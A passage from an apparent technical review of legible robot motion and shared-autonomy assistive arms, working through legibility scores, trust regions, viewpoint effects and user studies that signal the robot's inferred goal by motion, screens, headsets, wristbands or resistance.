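The robot finds a legible path by gradient ascent. It starts with the most predictable path, stored as a list of points, and works out which way to shift each point to raise the legibility score. It then shifts all the points slightly, spreading the changes along the path to keep it smooth, and repeats. For the mug, this pushes the path out to the right. In the doctoral thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan points out that exaggeration is one of Disney's twelve principles of animation, and that here it resulted from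 the mathematics without anyone programming it.

The difficulty is that more exaggeration keeps looking better. The table shows what happens as the path to the mug swings further right.

| Path to the mug through | Extra distance | Observer's probability for the mug at that point |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | none | 0.61 |
| (1.5, 2) | 11% | 0.76 |
| (3, 2) | 56% | 0.84 |
| (10, 2) | 371% | 0.88 |

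With path length as the cost, the probability cannot exceed 0.88, because the hand can never be more than two units nearer to the mug than to the fork. Dragan and Srinivasa used a different cost, the sum of squared speeds along the path, which imposes no such limit. They proved that with two goals, shifting the path away from the wrong one always raises the score, so maximizing the score can make the path arbitrarily strange.

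A real observer who saw the hand go out to (10, 2) would probably stop comparing the fork with the mug, and might decide that the robot was broken or was reaching for something else. The formula leaves out both possibilities, because it divides all the probability among the listed goals.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by limiting the cost:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \text{legibility}(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C[\xi]\le B$$

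They call the set of paths within the limit $B$ a trust region because the observer model is still believable for these paths. On the table, a limit of 4.6 units allows the path through (1.5, 2), which is 4.56 units long, and excludes the one through (3, 2), which is 6.43 units long. Once a path reaches the limit, the robot can reshape it only in ways that don't increase its cost.

### Testing the limit

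The 2014 paper tested the idea on 320 more people recruited online, 297 of whom gave usable answers. Each watched the dot follow one of seven paths, which were the most predictable path and the most legible paths under limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The limits are in units of summed squared speed, so they don't translate into distances on the table.

The limit accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than the type of reach had in the first experiment. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path, and average legibility was highest at 40. Legibility did not fall significantly at higher limits, even at 320, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to.

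The scores did not reflect a problem in the middle of the movement. At the highest limit, people tended either to guess almost immediately or to wait until the dot had nearly arrived. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path and then had to guess the goal and say how confident they were. Confidence, with wrong guesses counted against it, was higher at a limit of 40 than at 320 or for the predictable path. The paper gives a p-value of 0.45 for the comparison between 40 and 320, but the test statistic, 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom, implies about 0.02. People were also much more inclined at 320 to think the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001).

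The studies therefore support some limit on exaggeration, though it is hard to say where it should be. Extreme exaggeration did little harm to people who guessed early but confused those who were still watching halfway through. The best value, 40, applies to one dot, one layout and one cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest learning the limit for each user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is. They also acknowledge that a limit keeps the robot away from paths where the observer model fails but does not correct the model.

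Watching a video is also easier than working next to a robot. In a study reported in Dragan's thesis, people shared a workspace with a robot, and legible motion made the collaboration more efficient and fluent than predictable motion did. Predictable motion did better, by a wider margin, than motion that only reached the goal and avoided collisions.

### A goal in the middle, and an obstacle

Exaggeration moves the hand away from the wrong object, which isn't possible when there are wrong objects on both sides. Suppose a plate stands at (0,4), between the fork and the mug, and the robot is reaching for the plate. Halfway along the straight path, at (0,2), the observer's probability for the plate is 0.36, barely more than the one in three it started with. If the hand swings to the right instead, through (1,2), the plate's probability falls to 0.33 and the mug becomes the most likely goal at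 0.47. The most legible path to a middle goal is the predictable one, as Dragan and Srinivasa found in their three-goal example, but it still isn't very legible.

The plate also makes the mug harder to recognise. With three objects, the observer's probability for the mug is 0.40 at (0.5, 2) and 0.53 at (1.5, 2). The detour still helps, but it no longer makes the goal clear.

People expect a robot to keep well away from obstacles, so the cost should include a penalty for getting close. When Dragan and Srinivasa added one, the optimizer moved the path closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because that made the goal on that side more probable. In a home, the obstacle might be a glass of water or the user's arm. A limit on the total cost restrains this behaviour but doesn't rule it out, since a path with one very close pass can still be within the limit. It would be safer to forbid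 paths that go within a fixed distance of the obstacle.

### What the observer can see

The score so far assumes an observer who sees the hand's exact position at every moment. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa drop this assumption. They project the path and the goals onto the picture the observer sees, and calculate the costs there. One of their examples is an observer whose wheelchair has a robot arm attached.

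For example, a user might sit to the left of the table and look across it from 9 degrees above the horizontal, an angle from one of their studies. If we ignore perspective, a sideways step of one unit moves the hand by only 0.16 units in this user's view. At the bend in the path through (1.5, 2), the probability for the mug falls from 0.76 to 0.51. The robot would do better to exaggerate upwards, because the mug is further from this user than the fork and so appears higher. If the hand keeps to the straight line over the table but rises by one unit at the halfway point, the probability there is 0.54, which is only slightly better, for about the same extra distance.

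The user studies found a similar pattern. In an online study with 196 usable responses, a moving dot was more legible when the robot had planned its path for the observer's side view (p = 0.040). Nikolaidis and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm from two viewpoints, with 278 responses. People named the right goal 44% of the time when the path suited their viewpoint and 20% when it assumed an observer who could see everything. If they were choosing between two bottles, as in the earlier scenes, both figures are below the 50% expected by chance. Because most people guessed wrong even when the path suited their viewpoint, Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the robot may need to use its head and torso as well.

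In the dot study, scores fell near the end, when the dot came down towards the bottle, and several people thought it was changing goals. This does not fit the formula, because with path length as the cost, moving straight towards a goal can only make that goal more probable. People seem to respond to the direction of movement as well as the position.

Objects can also block the observer's view of the robot's hand. The hand's exact path while hidden doesn't affect what the observer infers, so the robot should move directly while hidden and exaggerate its motion only where the observer can see it. Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this on 94 people with a dot that passed behind a screen with a small window in it. People found the planned path, which took the dot past the window, more legible than a path of equal cost that missed the window (p = 0.010).

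Mobile robots have a related problem, since people often aren't looking at them. *Legibot* (2024) excludes from its calculation any part of the path outside the observer's field of view. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, by Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni, has robot waiters make their revealing movements where a particular customer can easily see them. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) considers several observers at once and covers both legible motion and motion that is deliberately hard to read. An arm on a wheelchair is an easier case because it usually has one observer, who sits in a known place.

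### When observers expect different things

Every version of the score depends on the cost function that the observer has in mind, and the five answers about HERB suggest that people may not share one. Dragan and Srinivasa propose two remedies. The robot can ask observers to demonstrate the movements they expect and infer a cost function from these, though this is difficult for arms with many joints. Alternatively, observers can get used to the robot. In preliminary tests, familiarity helped with smooth, direct motion but helped much less when the motion was less natural.

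A third approach is to learn the observer model from data instead of writing it by hand, as *SLOT-V* (2022) does for robot arms. Someone who uses the same arm every day would be a good source of this data, but they would also get used to the arm, so a model learned in the first week might be out of date by the second month.

Observers can also differ in what they want to know. A person who meets a robot in a hallway may care more about which side it will pass on than about where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) tests the hypothesis that legible motion works better when it shows the passing side than when it shows the destination.

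### Straight paths against curved ones

The main conflicting finding is that straight motion conveyed the goal better than curved motion. For *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had 30 people sit near a real Baxter robot, which reached for one of ten target cups in a row of fifteen. As the arm moved, each person turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was reaching for. They watched 150 eight-second reaches in all, covering five kinds of path.

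People settled on the right cup soonest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at its target. An exaggerated curve with the hand pointing came second. The path that turned the joints as little as possible was generally the worst, partly because the hand often overshot the cup and came back. (This "shortest" path is short in joint angles. It is not a straight line on the table.)

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the crowded row of cups, and the legibility score supports their explanation. The cup numbers in the paper suggest that even the outermost targets had other cups beyond them. If so, every target was a middle goal, and the score's formula predicts that swinging to one side on the way to a middle goal will mislead people. Their result is therefore evidence against using curves everywhere, but it doesn't discredit the score.

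The evidence that straight paths beat curved ones is also weaker than the ranking suggests. The paper lists which pairs of path types differed significantly, for three blocks of trials and three levels of accuracy, and the straight and curved pointing paths never appear as a pair. There is better evidence that people recognised the target sooner when the hand pointed at the cup than when it moved along the same straight line pointing down. Path length measured at the hand's position does not capture where the hand is pointing.

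Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, studied what people do when they try to be legible. Fourteen people reached for one of two bottles, sometimes after being told to make their choice clear through movement alone. When trying to be clear, they took longer (750 milliseconds instead of 650), opened their hand fully earlier in the reach, and often changed their grip. They exaggerated their path noticeably only in a few awkward layouts, where one bottle was partly behind the other.

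Kebüde and colleagues then gave these cues to a simulated arm and showed 30 people 96 videos of it. The score was the fraction of the video that had played before a correct guess, or 1 for a wrong guess, so lower was better. The average was 0.53 with no cues, 0.63 with exaggeration alone, 0.49 with exaggeration and a change of grip, and 0.44 with all four cues. Kebüde and colleagues think exaggeration alone may have worsened the score because everyone watched from across the table on a flat screen, which makes depth hard to judge. Grip changes and slower movement would be worth trying on an assistive arm, although slower movement would lengthen meals for users who already find eating with the arm tedious.

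In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (2016), Bodden, Rakita and colleagues compared the competing designs. According to Kebüde and colleagues' summary, no design was best overall, and straight motion could be as expressive as curved motion, depending on how human-like the robot was.

*Through the Clutter* (2024) introduces a planner for crowded scenes that measures how cluttered the surroundings are and uses this to plan legible motion. With few objects, it did about as well as an existing legible planner. The paper reports that when there were 20 objects in front of a Baxter robot, people watching in person found the new planner's motion significantly more legible.

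### Learning to move legibly

Optimizing a path from scratch becomes slow for an arm with many joints and obstacles around it, because the robot needs $V_G$, the lowest cost of reaching each goal, from every point it considers. Recent methods learn from examples instead. *Automate Legibility through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, the difficulty of specifying by hand how legible each action is. Experts who do this tend to be subjective and inconsistent, and the work becomes unmanageable in complex problems. The method uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour what it is trying to achieve, to recover a legibility function and an ordinary reward function together and balance the two.

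Other groups use diffusion models, which start with random noise and turn it step by step into a path like those in their training data. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) wanted designers to be able to adjust how legible a robot's motion is. They generated many curved paths to each goal, ranked them by legibility, and labelled them from -1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). One diffusion model learned to generate a path for a requested label, and a second converted the path into arm movements.

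Their ranking uses a simpler observer, who judges only how near the hand is to each goal. For the fork and the mug, the probability works out as

$$P(\text{mug})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x_1/\sigma^2}}$$

where $x_1$ is the hand's left-right position and $\sigma$ sets how sharply distance counts. With $\sigma=1$, the probability is 0.73 at (0.5, 2) and 0.95 at (1.5, 2). How far forward the hand has gone makes no difference, and a move to the right always helps. The training curves stay within set bounds, which in effect gives the robot a trust region. But the bounds restrict where the curves can go, and nobody has checked at what point they start to baffle people.

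In simulated reaching tasks, the robot always reached its goal, and its paths became steadily more legible by this measure as the label rose. At the highest label, its paths were as legible as those from *Legibility Diffuser*, an earlier diffusion method that aims only for maximum legibility. For one of the targets in the three-dimensional task, the two methods scored 3.88 and 3.85 on a measure of distance from the wrong object, compared with 3.05 for an ordinary diffusion model.

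Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, make the robot exaggerate its motion only when another object lies inside an ellipse drawn around the route to the goal. In that case, a small added network steers the diffusion model towards legible paths. Otherwise, a second network steers it towards efficient paths. They trained each network on the top 20% of 200 demonstrations, ranked by legibility for the first and efficiency for the second.

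In ambiguous block-reaching scenes, this method scored 0.70 for keeping away from the wrong block and 0.43 for efficiency, on scales normalised to the training data. *Legibility Diffuser* scored 0.89 and 0.13, so it kept farther from the wrong block but took much longer paths. In unambiguous scenes, this method scored 0.80 for efficiency and *Legibility Diffuser* scored 0.31. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues rebuilt *Legibility Diffuser* because its code was not available, and a different setting might have narrowed the gap.

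Both diffusion studies measured legibility by geometry, mainly by how far the hand stayed from the wrong object, and neither asked people to guess the robot's goal. Kebüde and colleagues' arm also moved away from the wrong object when it exaggerated its motion, but people guessed its goal less accurately. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) offers a more direct measure, which is to show people part of a movement and count the share who name the right goal. This works for any path, so it would allow the diffusion methods to be compared with the older ones on the same measure.

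Speed is another obstacle to using these methods in shared autonomy. On a real arm, the method of Jacquet Crétides and colleagues took about five seconds on average to generate a movement. That may be acceptable for a robot reaching for a block on its own, but a user with a joystick can change direction several times in five seconds, and the robot would have to replan its legible path each time.

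## Showing the user which goal the robot has inferred

Legible assistance applies legible motion to shared autonomy. As the robot assists, it moves in a way that shows the user which goal it has inferred. Unlike an ordinary observer, the user already knows the correct goal and only has to notice whether the robot has inferred it too. If the robot is wrong, its motion should reveal the mistake. The user also needs some idea of how sure the robot is before letting go of the joystick.

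### Scoring one movement at a time

Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score rates a whole path. Liu and colleagues score single movements, so the robot can choose afresh at every step, 30 times a second in their studies. The score treats the robot's movement as if the user had made it:

$$L(a)=\ln P(a\mid x,g^*)-\max_{g\neq g^*}\ln P(a\mid x,g)$$

$g^*$ is the goal the robot thinks most likely, $x$ is the hand's position, and $P$ is the noisily rational user model that the robot also uses to interpret joystick input. The score is high when a user who wanted $g^*$ would be much more likely to make movement $a$ than a user who wanted any other goal. It is zero when another goal fits the movement equally well, and negative when another goal fits better.

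Suppose the hand is at (0,0), the robot favours the mug, and it considers a one-unit step 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The step ends 3.17 units from the mug and 3.47 from the fork, so it gains 0.95 units on the mug and 0.65 on the fork. The effort penalty is the same for both goals and so, by symmetry, is the denominator of the user model, which means that both cancel. With $\beta$ at 4.65 as before,

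$$L=4.65\times(0.95-0.65)=1.40$$

A user who wanted the mug would be about four times as likely ($e^{1.40}$) to make this step as one who wanted the fork. A step straight towards the mug scores 0.71, so a user who wanted the mug would be about twice as likely to make it.

The robot then weighs legibility against progress. If $d(a)$ is the distance left to the inferred goal after the movement, it chooses

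$$a^*=\arg\max_a\big[\lambda L(a)-d(a)\big]$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is ordinary shared autonomy. The table gives the total for four steps and three values of $\lambda$.

| One-unit step from (0,0) | $L$ | Distance left | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the mug (14° right) | 0.71 | 3.12 | **-3.12** | -2.98 | -2.42 |
| 30° right | 1.40 | 3.17 | -3.17 | **-2.89** | -1.77 |
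| 60° right | 2.16 | 3.50 | -3.50 | -3.07 | **-1.35** |
| 90° right | 2.20 | 4.00 | -4.00 | -3.56 | -1.80 |

Turning from 60 to 90 degrees adds almost nothing to the score and reduces progress by half a unit, so the robot still makes some forward movement even when $\lambda$ is large. Liu and colleagues also consider only directions within a cone around the direct route. The cone limits exaggeration at each step, much as the trust region does for a whole path.

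The score depends on which goal is leading but not on its probability. A robot that gives the mug 51% therefore exaggerates just as much as one that gives it 99%.

### How much control the robot takes

Confidence shows up in the robot's share of the control instead. If $\alpha$ is that share, as in the blending formula, the settings that Liu and colleagues used work out as

$$\alpha=0.4+0.4\,c\,n$$

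The factor $c$ rises from 0 to 1 as the probability of the leading goal rises from 0.6 to 1. The factor $n$ rises from 0 to 1 as the hand's distance from that goal falls from 80% to 10% of the workspace's diagonal.

If the table's diagonal is 7.5 units and the robot gives the mug a 90% probability, the robot's share of control is 51% at (0,0) and 69% one unit from the mug. When the probabilities are 50/50, its share is 40%. The user then has only 60% of the control, although Liu and colleagues describe the low-confidence setting as preserving full user control. Gopinath and Argall's robot, by contrast, would not help at all at 50/50.

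If the user lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely, however unsure it is of the goal. This lets people hand over the task once they see that the robot has inferred the right goal. But someone who pauses to rest, or to work out which way to push, would see the arm move decisively towards an object that the robot rates as only slightly more likely than the others.

### Twenty people and a dot

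Liu and colleagues first tested the method with 20 people, who used a game controller to steer a dot across a screen to one of two objects. The objects were only about 2 degrees apart as seen from the starting point, compared with 28 degrees for the fork and the mug. Halfway through each of 15 trials, the program paused so that participants could report whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred. Participants then did one more trial per setting and rated it from 1 to 10. Only $\lambda$ changed, and the rule for sharing control stayed the same.

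| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=5$ | $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the robot understood" | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correct answer about the inferred goal | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With ordinary assistance, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Legible assistance raised correct answers to nearly 100%, and average steering effort fell by 47%. Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 made no significant difference to any of the three.

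The two questions overlap more than they seem to. Participants knew their own goal, so anyone who felt understood could name that goal without studying the motion closely, and would be right whenever the robot had inferred it correctly. The results for the first question also include every "yes", whether or not the robot was right. The motion must still have caused the improvement, since nothing else differed, but the figures don't show how well people would notice that the robot had inferred the wrong goal.

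The layout also favoured the method. With objects 2 degrees apart, most of a direct route gives almost no indication of which one the robot is heading for. The fork and the mug are easier to tell apart, so exaggeration helps less there.

Some participants found the motion at the strongest setting, $\lambda=10$, very clear but overly assertive, and preferred $\lambda=5$. Liu and colleagues conclude that designers should balance clarity against subtlety. The strongest setting may have seemed too assertive because the arm keeps swinging wide even after the user has understood the robot and gains nothing from further exaggeration.

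### Fifteen people and a robot arm

The second study used a six-joint Dobot CR5 arm and two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Fifteen people did five trials with ordinary assistance and five with legible assistance, in random order and without knowing which was which.

Average ratings rose from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10 for intuitiveness and from 5.28 to 8.17 for collaboration. Control effort fell 27%, from 19.96 to 14.50 (p = 0.004). Trials took longer, 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91 (p < 0.001), because the arm no longer took the shortest route.

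Control effort here means the average size of the user's input at each moment, so it can understate the total effort in a longer trial. Multiplying the averages by the durations suggests that people steered about 18% less per reach. That reduction is still worth 1.2 extra seconds, at least for someone whose hand tires easily. The analysis did not account for any impairments participants had, so it is unknown whether such users would accept a slower reach in exchange for less steering.

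Liu and colleagues did not ask people in this study to name the robot's goal, because stopping the arm halfway would have been disruptive and possibly unsafe. The evidence that people understood the robot is therefore indirect. The researchers cite the 0.93 correlation between the two ratings and call perceived understanding the primary driver of good collaboration. I would expect a high correlation anyway when people answer two similar questions in a row about the same trial. The fall in steering is better evidence because it is a change in people's behavior.

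The arm also used $\lambda=1$, a fifth of the middle setting used on the screen, so the study didn't test whether strong exaggeration feels even more assertive when a real arm does it.

### More than two objects, and the wrong time to be clear

Both studies had only two targets. Liu and colleagues say that crowded scenes, and targets one behind the other, are still open problems. Judging by the score, crowded scenes may be difficult, because a goal in the middle is as hard to reveal with single steps as with whole paths. For the plate at (0,4), the best step is straight ahead, and it scores only about 0.2, which means that a user who wanted the plate would be just 1.2 times as likely to make that step as one who wanted the fork.

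The timing of the robot's control is harder to defend. Legible motion is most useful early, while the user is still deciding whether to keep steering, but the robot's share of control is largest near the goal, when there is little left to reveal. At (0,0), a one-unit step straight toward the mug brings the robot 1 unit closer to the mug and 0.85 units closer to the fork. One unit away from the mug, the same step brings it 1 unit closer to the mug and only 0.01 units closer to the fork, so the robot doesn't need to exaggerate its motion.

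Liu and colleagues argue that legibility matters most near the goal, where it is most important to tell the goals apart. That may hold for objects as close together as theirs. Leaving the user in charge early on also makes sense, because the robot has seen few inputs and may be wrong. But the robot could keep a small share of the control at the start and use it to exaggerate its movement more, then move more directly as the hand approaches the goal. This would require lowering $\lambda$ as the hand gets closer, whereas Liu and colleagues kept it fixed.

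### When the robot is sure and wrong

Neither study tested a robot that was confident about the wrong goal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that clear, high-authority assistance could make a robot's wrong belief harder for the user to ignore.

Exaggerating the motion exposes a wrong inference sooner. Suppose the user wants the fork, but the robot is confident that the goal is the mug. A direct step moves the hand 0.24 units to the right, while an exaggerated step at 60 degrees moves it 0.87 units, which is much easier to notice. But the exaggerated step also leaves the hand 3.97 units from the fork instead of 3.27, so the user has to move it farther to correct the mistake.

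Users may also struggle to turn the arm round. When the hand is one unit from the mug and the robot's belief that the mug is the goal is at 90%, the user has 31% of the control. If the user pushes directly away at full speed, the hand keeps moving towards the mug at 37% of full speed until the belief falls. If the belief is at 100% and the hand is close to the mug, it moves towards the mug at 60% of full speed.

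In an early experiment, reported in *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa had eight people steer the robot HERB with their own arm movements to the farther of two objects. In some trials the robot assisted towards the nearer one instead. The robot grew more confident as its hand approached the target it had inferred, and in the aggressive mode it took over completely once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks took 30 seconds longer when the robot had the wrong target, and the average task took about 28 seconds. Aggressive help towards the wrong target did the most damage. Participants who had seen the robot make a mistake stopped trusting the aggressive mode and said they could not tell from the robot's motion whether it had the right target.

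Their comments are a good argument for legible assistance. But the results are also a reason to worry about giving the robot more control as it nears the goal, as Liu and colleagues' rule does. One difference is that Liu and colleagues' robot infers the goal from the user's inputs alone, so its own approach to the mug does not make it more confident. In the simulations of *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), though, once the robot was confident that a user wanted one coffee cup, the user could no longer reach another, because the joystick now controlled how to grasp the cup instead of which cup to approach.

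The exaggerated movement that best shows the robot's belief can also take the hand to a place where the user's next press gives little evidence of whether that belief is correct. For example, if the robot steered alone with $\lambda=0.2$, it would swing out to about (1.5,3) before curving back to the mug. Both objects are to the left of that point. Under the standard user model, someone in left-right mode who wants the mug presses "left" there 96% of the time, and someone who wants the fork almost always does. On the straight path at the same height, at (0.75,3), the user who wants the mug presses "right" 84% of the time, while the user who wants the fork presses "left". Active disambiguation would therefore avoid the point at (1.5,3). However, a user who can see the robot's belief may not press as the standard model predicts, and the robot would then need a different model to interpret the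 presses.

### An earlier robot that exaggerated its help

Legibility had been both proposed and implemented in shared autonomy before the work of Liu and colleagues, who write that they introduce it there for the first time. Dragan and Srinivasa listed legible behaviour among the open challenges for shared control in 2013. Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) built a robot that exaggerates its assistance towards the goal it has inferred. Liu and colleagues do not cite their paper, *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy*.

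Jonnavittula and Losey designed their robot's motions to teach people how to steer it. Every robot that infers goals has a convention, a rule that links inputs to goals, and new users don't know it. Most people who want the mug would push the stick straight at it. Under the user model above, that raises the robot's belief that they want the mug only from 50% to 67%, while a push at 60 degrees to the right would raise it to 90%. The robot demonstrates the better input by moving that way itself, so that the user might copy it next time.

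At each step, the robot finds the most likely goal $g^*$ and makes the movement that would raise its own belief in $g^*$ the most if the user had made it:

$$a=\arg\max_a\frac{P(a\mid x,g^*)}{\sum_g P(a\mid x,g)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{g^*}(x)-Q_{g^*}(x,a)\le\epsilon$$

Here $V_{g^*}$ is the best total reward the robot could get for that goal and $Q_{g^*}$ is what it would get if it made movement $a$ first, so $\epsilon$ limits how much progress the robot may give up. With two goals, the fraction equals $1/(1+e^{-L})$, where $L$ is Liu and colleagues' score, so the two methods rank movements in the same order. With more goals the rankings can differ, because Liu and colleagues compare $g^*$ only with its closest rival.

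Liu and colleagues limit exaggeration by weighting legibility against progress, while Jonnavittula and Losey cap the progress the robot may lose. With a cap of 0.1 units, the robot may step 30 degrees to the right, which loses 0.05 units, but not 60 degrees, which loses 0.38. In Jonnavittula and Losey's study, the cap started at 0.04 and shrank to zero as the hand approached the goal. Exaggeration was therefore strongest at the start, which makes more sense than giving the robot its greatest influence at the end.

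Jonnavittula and Losey also proved that if people have to discover the convention by trial and error, the expected number of wrong inputs grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. That number stays below a fixed limit if the robot demonstrates the convention. The proof assumes that users try different inputs and copy what the robot does, and this assumption needs testing.

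Twenty-seven people took part in the experiment, split into three groups. One group used ordinary shared autonomy, one used it with written instructions for steering, and one used the exaggerating robot. In the first part, people reached for a soup can or a notepad in three layouts, with the objects closer together each time. A participant succeeded if they finished the task with fewer joystick inputs than the average across all participants. The exaggerating robot's group succeeded more often than the group with ordinary assistance in all three layouts, and more often than the group with instructions in two of them (p < 0.05 in each case). When one group needs few inputs, the average falls, which makes it harder for the other groups to succeed.

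What people learned did not carry over to a new layout. When they then steered without assistance, the robot's confidence in their true goal was only 2 to 4 percentage points higher than before the training, whichever method they had trained with. Jonnavittula and Losey suggest that people saw no reason to exaggerate when the robot simply did what they commanded.

The last part used a deliberately odd convention, in which small left-right movements meant "open the drawer" and large ones meant "fetch the soup can". People who saw the robot demonstrate the convention did better than people who read about it. This is probably the clearest evidence that users can learn something from assistive motion that they would not have worked out alone.

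Eight of the nine people who used the exaggerating robot adapted after one or two interactions. The ninth never adapted and, confused by the robot's interventions, pushed the opposite way to cancel them and headed straight for the goal. Jonnavittula and Losey propose adding written instructions to explain the arm's odd movements to such users. With only nine people in the group, the share of users who would react this way could be much larger or smaller than one in nine.

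Others had used legible motion in shared autonomy before Liu and colleagues, who used it for a different purpose. They also directly tested whether users could tell which goal the robot had inferred, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey measured only whether people steered better.

### Screens and headsets

A robot can also show the inferred goal without changing how it moves. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) distinguish implicit communication, where people watch what the robot does, from explicit communication, where the robot sends people a signal to show what it has learned. They note that a robot can use both.

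An explicit signal can distinguish 51% confidence in a goal from 99%, which Liu and colleagues' legibility score cannot do. Users may not need that much detail. Belsare and colleagues tested four signals with 25 participants. On a tablet, the robot either drew a box around the inferred object or drew boxes around all the candidates with a percentage for each. Through headphones, it either named the inferred object or read out the likely candidates with their percentages. None of the four signals improved agreement on the goal significantly more than the others.

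People preferred different formats for different tasks. When they put groceries on a shelf, 52% liked the screen with all the percentages best. When they sorted recycling on a cluttered table, only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. Only the single box during sorting significantly raised trust (from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7). Few people liked hearing the percentages, and one could not concentrate because of them.

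Brooks and Szafir got a less encouraging result for showing the goal alone. Their 27 participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay images on the real scene, and steered a robot to grasp four objects spread on a table. One group saw no overlay, another saw a sphere around the inferred object, and a third saw the sphere and a trail of virtual robot hands along the planned path. The share of each successful grasp that people left to the robot was 33% with no overlay, 39% with the sphere, and 58% with the sphere and path. Only the sphere and path together gave a significantly higher share than no overlay. Ratings of how predictable the robot was followed the same pattern.

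The two studies may disagree largely because Belsare and colleagues measured whether the user and robot agreed on a goal, while Brooks and Szafir measured whether the user let go. Brooks and Szafir also compared separate groups of people, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from the sphere. The layout may matter as well. With well-separated objects, users could probably guess the goal from the arm's direction, but the route puzzled them, since an arm sometimes has to move away from an object to get around the limits of its joints.

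This could be a problem for legible assistance, which makes the goal clearer by taking a route the user may not expect. Liu and colleagues' participants did steer less, but the two targets were so close together that the main uncertainty was which one was the goal. None of these studies compared legible motion with a display on the same task, so we don't know which works better. A display requires equipment and a place for the user to look, while legible motion makes every reach take longer.

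### Signals the user can feel

A screen or a moving arm can show the user the robot's inferred goal only while the user is watching. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback*, Mullen, Mosier and colleagues (2021) added a wristband to an augmented-reality headset. The wristband squeezes and vibrates when the robot needs help. The headset shows a path to each possible goal. Likely paths turn bright orange, and unlikely ones fade out.

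The robot assists by hindsight optimization and prompts the user when that method is about to make a costly compromise. The size of the compromise is

$$C(x)=\sum_g b(g)\,\big[Q_g(x,a_g)-Q_g(x,a_r)\big]$$

where $a_g$ is the best movement for goal $g$, $a_r$ is the movement the robot would make, and $Q_g$ is minus the squared distance left to $g$. At 50/50 between the fork and the mug, the robot moves straight ahead, and with one-unit steps $C$ rises from 0.25 at (0,0) to 0.47 at (0,2) and 0.83 at (0,3). With a threshold of 0.5, the prompt would come just after the halfway point.

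The robot then chooses the prompt whose answer has the highest information gain. Here it would vibrate the left and right sides of the wristband to prompt a sideways input. The wristband therefore partly serves the same purpose as active disambiguation, but it prompts the user for the informative input without moving the arm.

Ten people taught a robot arm four tasks while playing a game on a screen that faced away from it. Each person tried four setups: a display on the game screen, the headset alone, the wristband alone, and the headset with the wristband. The headset alone did not reduce the time people spent steering compared with the on-screen display (p = 0.55). People scored higher in the game with the wristband, whether or not they also wore the headset (p < 0.01), presumably because they could stop checking on the robot. The combination required the least steering and was the most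 popular. Several people found the headset uncomfortable, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that a well-placed screen with the wristband might work as well.

Resistance is another possible signal. In Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, the arm responds sluggishly when the user steers away from the direction the robot favours and more freely when they steer along it. While the robot is unsure, the damping on the user's movement is proportional to

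$$d_1-d_2\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the user's direction and the robot's, and $d_2$ grows with confidence. Above a confidence threshold, the robot switches from resisting to actively pulling the hand along.

Twelve people, nine with a background in robotics, used a game controller and a force-feedback device to grasp objects with a robot arm. With the changing resistance, they finished sooner and their commands agreed better with the robot's than with ordinary shared autonomy. Ten of the twelve preferred it, and the group rated its cues as easier to perceive and understand. But the shorter times don't show that people understood which goal the robot had inferred, because the added force also steered the arm and kept it away from awkward joint positions.

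Users also learn little from resistance when two goals lie in similar directions. Chen and colleagues set $d_1$ to 2. If $d_2$ is 1 and the robot favours the mug, a user at (0,0) meets only 12% more damping when steering towards the fork than when steering towards the mug. At (0,4), where the objects are in opposite directions, the user meets three times as much damping when steering towards the fork as when steering towards the mug.

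## What a user's input means once the robot's belief is visible

People steer differently when they can see which goal the robot has inferred. Suppose a screen beside the table shows the mug at 60% and the fork at 40%. A user who wants the mug may let go of the stick, while a user who wants the fork has a reason to push toward it at once. The standard user model, $P(u\mid x,g)$, assumes that an input $u$ depends only on the hand's position $x$ and the user's goal $g$, but the input now also depends on the belief the user has seen. A robot that shows its belief but keeps this model will misread some inputs and miss the evidence in a user's decision to do nothing.

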